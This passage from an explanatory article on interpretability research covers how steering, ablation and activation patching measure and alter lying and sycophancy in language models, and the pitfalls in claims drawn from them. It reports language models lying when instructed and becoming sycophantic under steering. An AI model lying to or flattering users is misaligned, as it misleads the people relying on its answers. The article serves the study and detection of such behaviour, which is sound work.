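If the three averages are −0.6 for honest transcripts, 0.2 for deceptive ones and −0.2 for steered ones, the NIE is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. Steering has moved the model's judgement halfway from honest to deceptive. The measure becomes unreliable when the model barely distinguishes the two kinds of transcript. If the honest and deceptive averages differ by only 0.04, steering that changes the average by 0.02 also gives an NIE of 0.5.

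Logistic regression averaged over tokens, the best detector on unfamiliar deception data, gave a poor steering direction:

| Transcripts | Difference of means, strength −2 | Difference of means, strength +2 | Logistic regression, strength −2 | Logistic regression, strength +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts like those in training | −0.23 | 1.53 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| AI Liar | −0.064 | 0.046 | 0.087 | −0.087 |

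A working direction should give negative values on the left and positive ones on the right. The difference of means did this in both rows, though its effect on AI Liar was tiny. Logistic regression barely worked on the training-like facts and had the opposite effect on AI Liar. On the Roleplaying set, the difference of means gave 0.349 at +2, but also 0.116 at −2, where the value should have been negative.

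The earlier two-coordinate example suggests why this can happen. The honest average was (0, 0), the deceptive average was (1, 0), and the classifier pointed along (1, −0.8). To raise the classifier's score from 0 to 1 by steering along this direction, researchers have to add (0.61, −0.49). The activation then has the same score as the deceptive average, but it has moved only 61% of the way along the coordinate that differs between the groups and has also shifted along the one that doesn't. If later layers respond only to the first coordinate, steering with the classifier is weaker than steering with the difference of means.

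The rule doesn't hold for every behaviour. For sycophancy, a difference of means taken at the last token detected it best, but the direction from an attention-weighted logistic regression steered best. Bajwa and Poesio think this is partly because the attention-weighted probe learned to focus on the final word, where the sycophantic and candid replies differ. They also chose the steering layers by how well the difference of means worked there, which gave that method a slight advantage.

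The best layer for detecting a behaviour can also differ from the best layers for steering it. Deception was easiest to detect at layer 12, inside the block of layers where steering worked best. Sycophancy was easiest to detect at layer 19, but steering worked best in layers 6 to 10. A layer-by-token scan that is brightest at layer 19 may therefore be a poor guide to where an intervention will work.

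### When two measures disagree

The NIE measures how steering changes the model's judgement of a transcript, not whether steering makes the model lie. Bajwa and Poesio therefore also had the steered model write its own replies. At each steering strength, another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 24 replies from 1 to 10 for the target behaviour and for coherence.

Steering had little effect on how deceptive the replies were. The average deception score never moved more than 1.4 points from its unsteered value of 2.1 on AI Liar, or more than 1.3 points from 6.7 on Roleplaying. The high starting value on Roleplaying suggests that the model often lied there without steering, which left less room for an increase. The score on AI Liar could have risen much further, so the small change there is stronger evidence that the directions don't readily induce lies.

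This doesn't contradict the rise in honesty from 20% to 60%. Huan and colleagues started from prompts that told the model to lie, while Bajwa and Poesio mainly tried to induce deception and did not test whether their directions could suppress it. It may be easier to stop a model from following an instruction to lie than to make it lie without one.

The two measures disagreed most on sycophancy about arithmetic. Steering with the difference of means at a strength of +1 gave an NIE of −0.92, so the model was less likely to call a transcript sycophantic. However, the judge scored the model's own replies 9.42 for sycophancy, up from about 1.0 without steering. The paper concludes that the NIE captures perception and the judge's score captures behaviour.

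Damage to the model could also contribute to the high sycophancy scores. Coherence fell from 9.21 at a strength of +0.5 to 4.17 at +1, where the replies were most sycophantic. A damaged model that mostly repeated the user's claim would get a high sycophancy score. Reading the replies could show whether this happened, and would also help to check the judge, whose scores nobody compared with human ratings.

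### How interventions can mislead

**Zeroing can create abnormal activity.** Suppose a head contributes 4 along some direction in honest runs and 6 in lying runs. Setting its output to 0 removes the difference, but also removes the contribution of at least 4 that the head makes in both kinds of run, which later layers may need. The model may then stop lying because its activity is abnormal. Replacing the output with its average, 5, or patching in the honest value, 4, removes the difference and keeps the output in the normal range. Removing a direction from the residual stream can cause the same problem as zeroing a head, because a projection of zero is not necessarily neutral.

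**Backup components can hide each other's role.** Suppose two heads both pass on the instruction to lie, and either is enough. Removing one has no effect, so each appears unnecessary, but removing both stops the lie. A greedy search that starts with single heads could miss this pair. The concern is realistic because, as Zou and colleagues note, some neural networks keep working surprisingly well after researchers remove whole layers, and language models have shown similar robustness.

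**Strong steering can damage the output.** On Roleplaying, the judge's coherence scores fell to 2.96 and 4.12 at the two extreme steering strengths. Huan and colleagues warn that much stronger steering could make the text less coherent or relevant, since their direction doesn't point exactly from lies to truthful answers. Steering several layers at once makes the total change harder to judge because the residual stream carries each addition forward. A strength of +1 in each of five layers could move the final activation much further than the gap between honest and deceptive answers.

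**Patching part of an activation can trigger a dormant pathway.** Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that changing activity along a chosen direction can alter the output even if the model doesn't normally use that direction to produce the behaviour.

For example, suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 in lying runs and −1 in honest runs, but no later layer uses it. The second is always 0 in normal runs, but later layers would produce a false answer if it became 1. The model's real lies come from somewhere else. A researcher patches the diagonal direction, (1, 1)/√2, from a lying run at (1, 0) into an honest run at (−1, 0). The patch replaces only the honest activation's position along the diagonal, which adds (1, 1) and gives (0, 1).

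The second coordinate is now 1, so the model gives a false answer. The diagonal direction also separates lying from honest runs, so the researcher has a convincing picture and a successful intervention. But the first coordinate has no effect on the answer, and the second never varies in normal use. Patching the whole activation would reveal this, because the honest run would move to (1, 0) and its answer would stay the same.

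The diagonal direction works for someone who only wants to control the model, and it may not matter to them that the model never uses it, but it does matter for a claim about how the model lies. Makelov and colleagues argue that this kind of patching needs additional evidence, though they don't conclude that researchers should abandon it. The head-patching experiments described above are less prone to this problem because they replace each head's whole output. Steering is more prone to it because an added direction can easily contain a component that the model rarely uses.

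### From an effect to a claim about lying

An intervention supports a claim about the change researchers made and the prompts they tested. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish three levels of causal question: whether two things occur together, whether changing one changes the other, and what would have happened in a particular case. Evidence for one level doesn't by itself answer questions at the next. They point out that ablating a component establishes the effect of that ablation, but doesn't show that the component is solely responsible for the behaviour.

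Averages such as the rise in honesty from 20% to 60% aren't enough to answer the third question. Steering could have produced that rise by turning 40% of the answers from lies into truths and leaving the rest unchanged, or by turning 60% from lies into truths and the 20% that were already honest into lies. To claim that steering would have prevented a particular lie, researchers need to compare the steered and unsteered answers to the question that prompted it.

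Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, describe three common problems with causal claims about a model's internal features, and the experiments on lying are open to all of them:

- The intervention may be non-specific, meaning that it affects several behaviours at once. Zeroing the 12 heads could also stop the model from following harmless instructions.
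- It may be inconsistent. Patching the same 46 heads gave 98.1% correct answers with one combination of prompt and topic and 40.2% with another.
- The cause may be underdetermined, because different changes have the same effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing MLPs, zeroing heads and adding a direction all reduce instructed lying.

Lee and colleagues argue that claims about a model's internals should be falsifiable, with predictable effects and clear criteria for success or failure. To test the claim that a direction in the model's activations causes lying, researchers could predict that steering with that direction will raise honesty by at least 20 percentage points on new lying prompts, that steering with random directions will raise it by less than 5 points, and that the model will still follow harmless instructions. If any of these predictions failed, that would count against the claim.

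The strongest claims below apply only if the picture has passed the controls for wording, topic and style, and the intervention has a larger effect than its matched random control.

| Evidence | Matched random control | Strongest claim it allows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture alone | Directions computed from random splits of honest replies | This activity accompanies lies on the kinds of prompt tested | Whether the activity affects the answer |
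| Picture plus steering | Random-split directions of the same length, added at the same layers and tokens | Adding this direction changes how often the model lies on these prompts | Whether the model uses the direction when it lies without steering |
| Picture plus ablation | The same number of random components of the same type, from the same layers | The model's lies on these prompts depend partly on this component | Whether the component is specific to lying, and whether other components also contribute |
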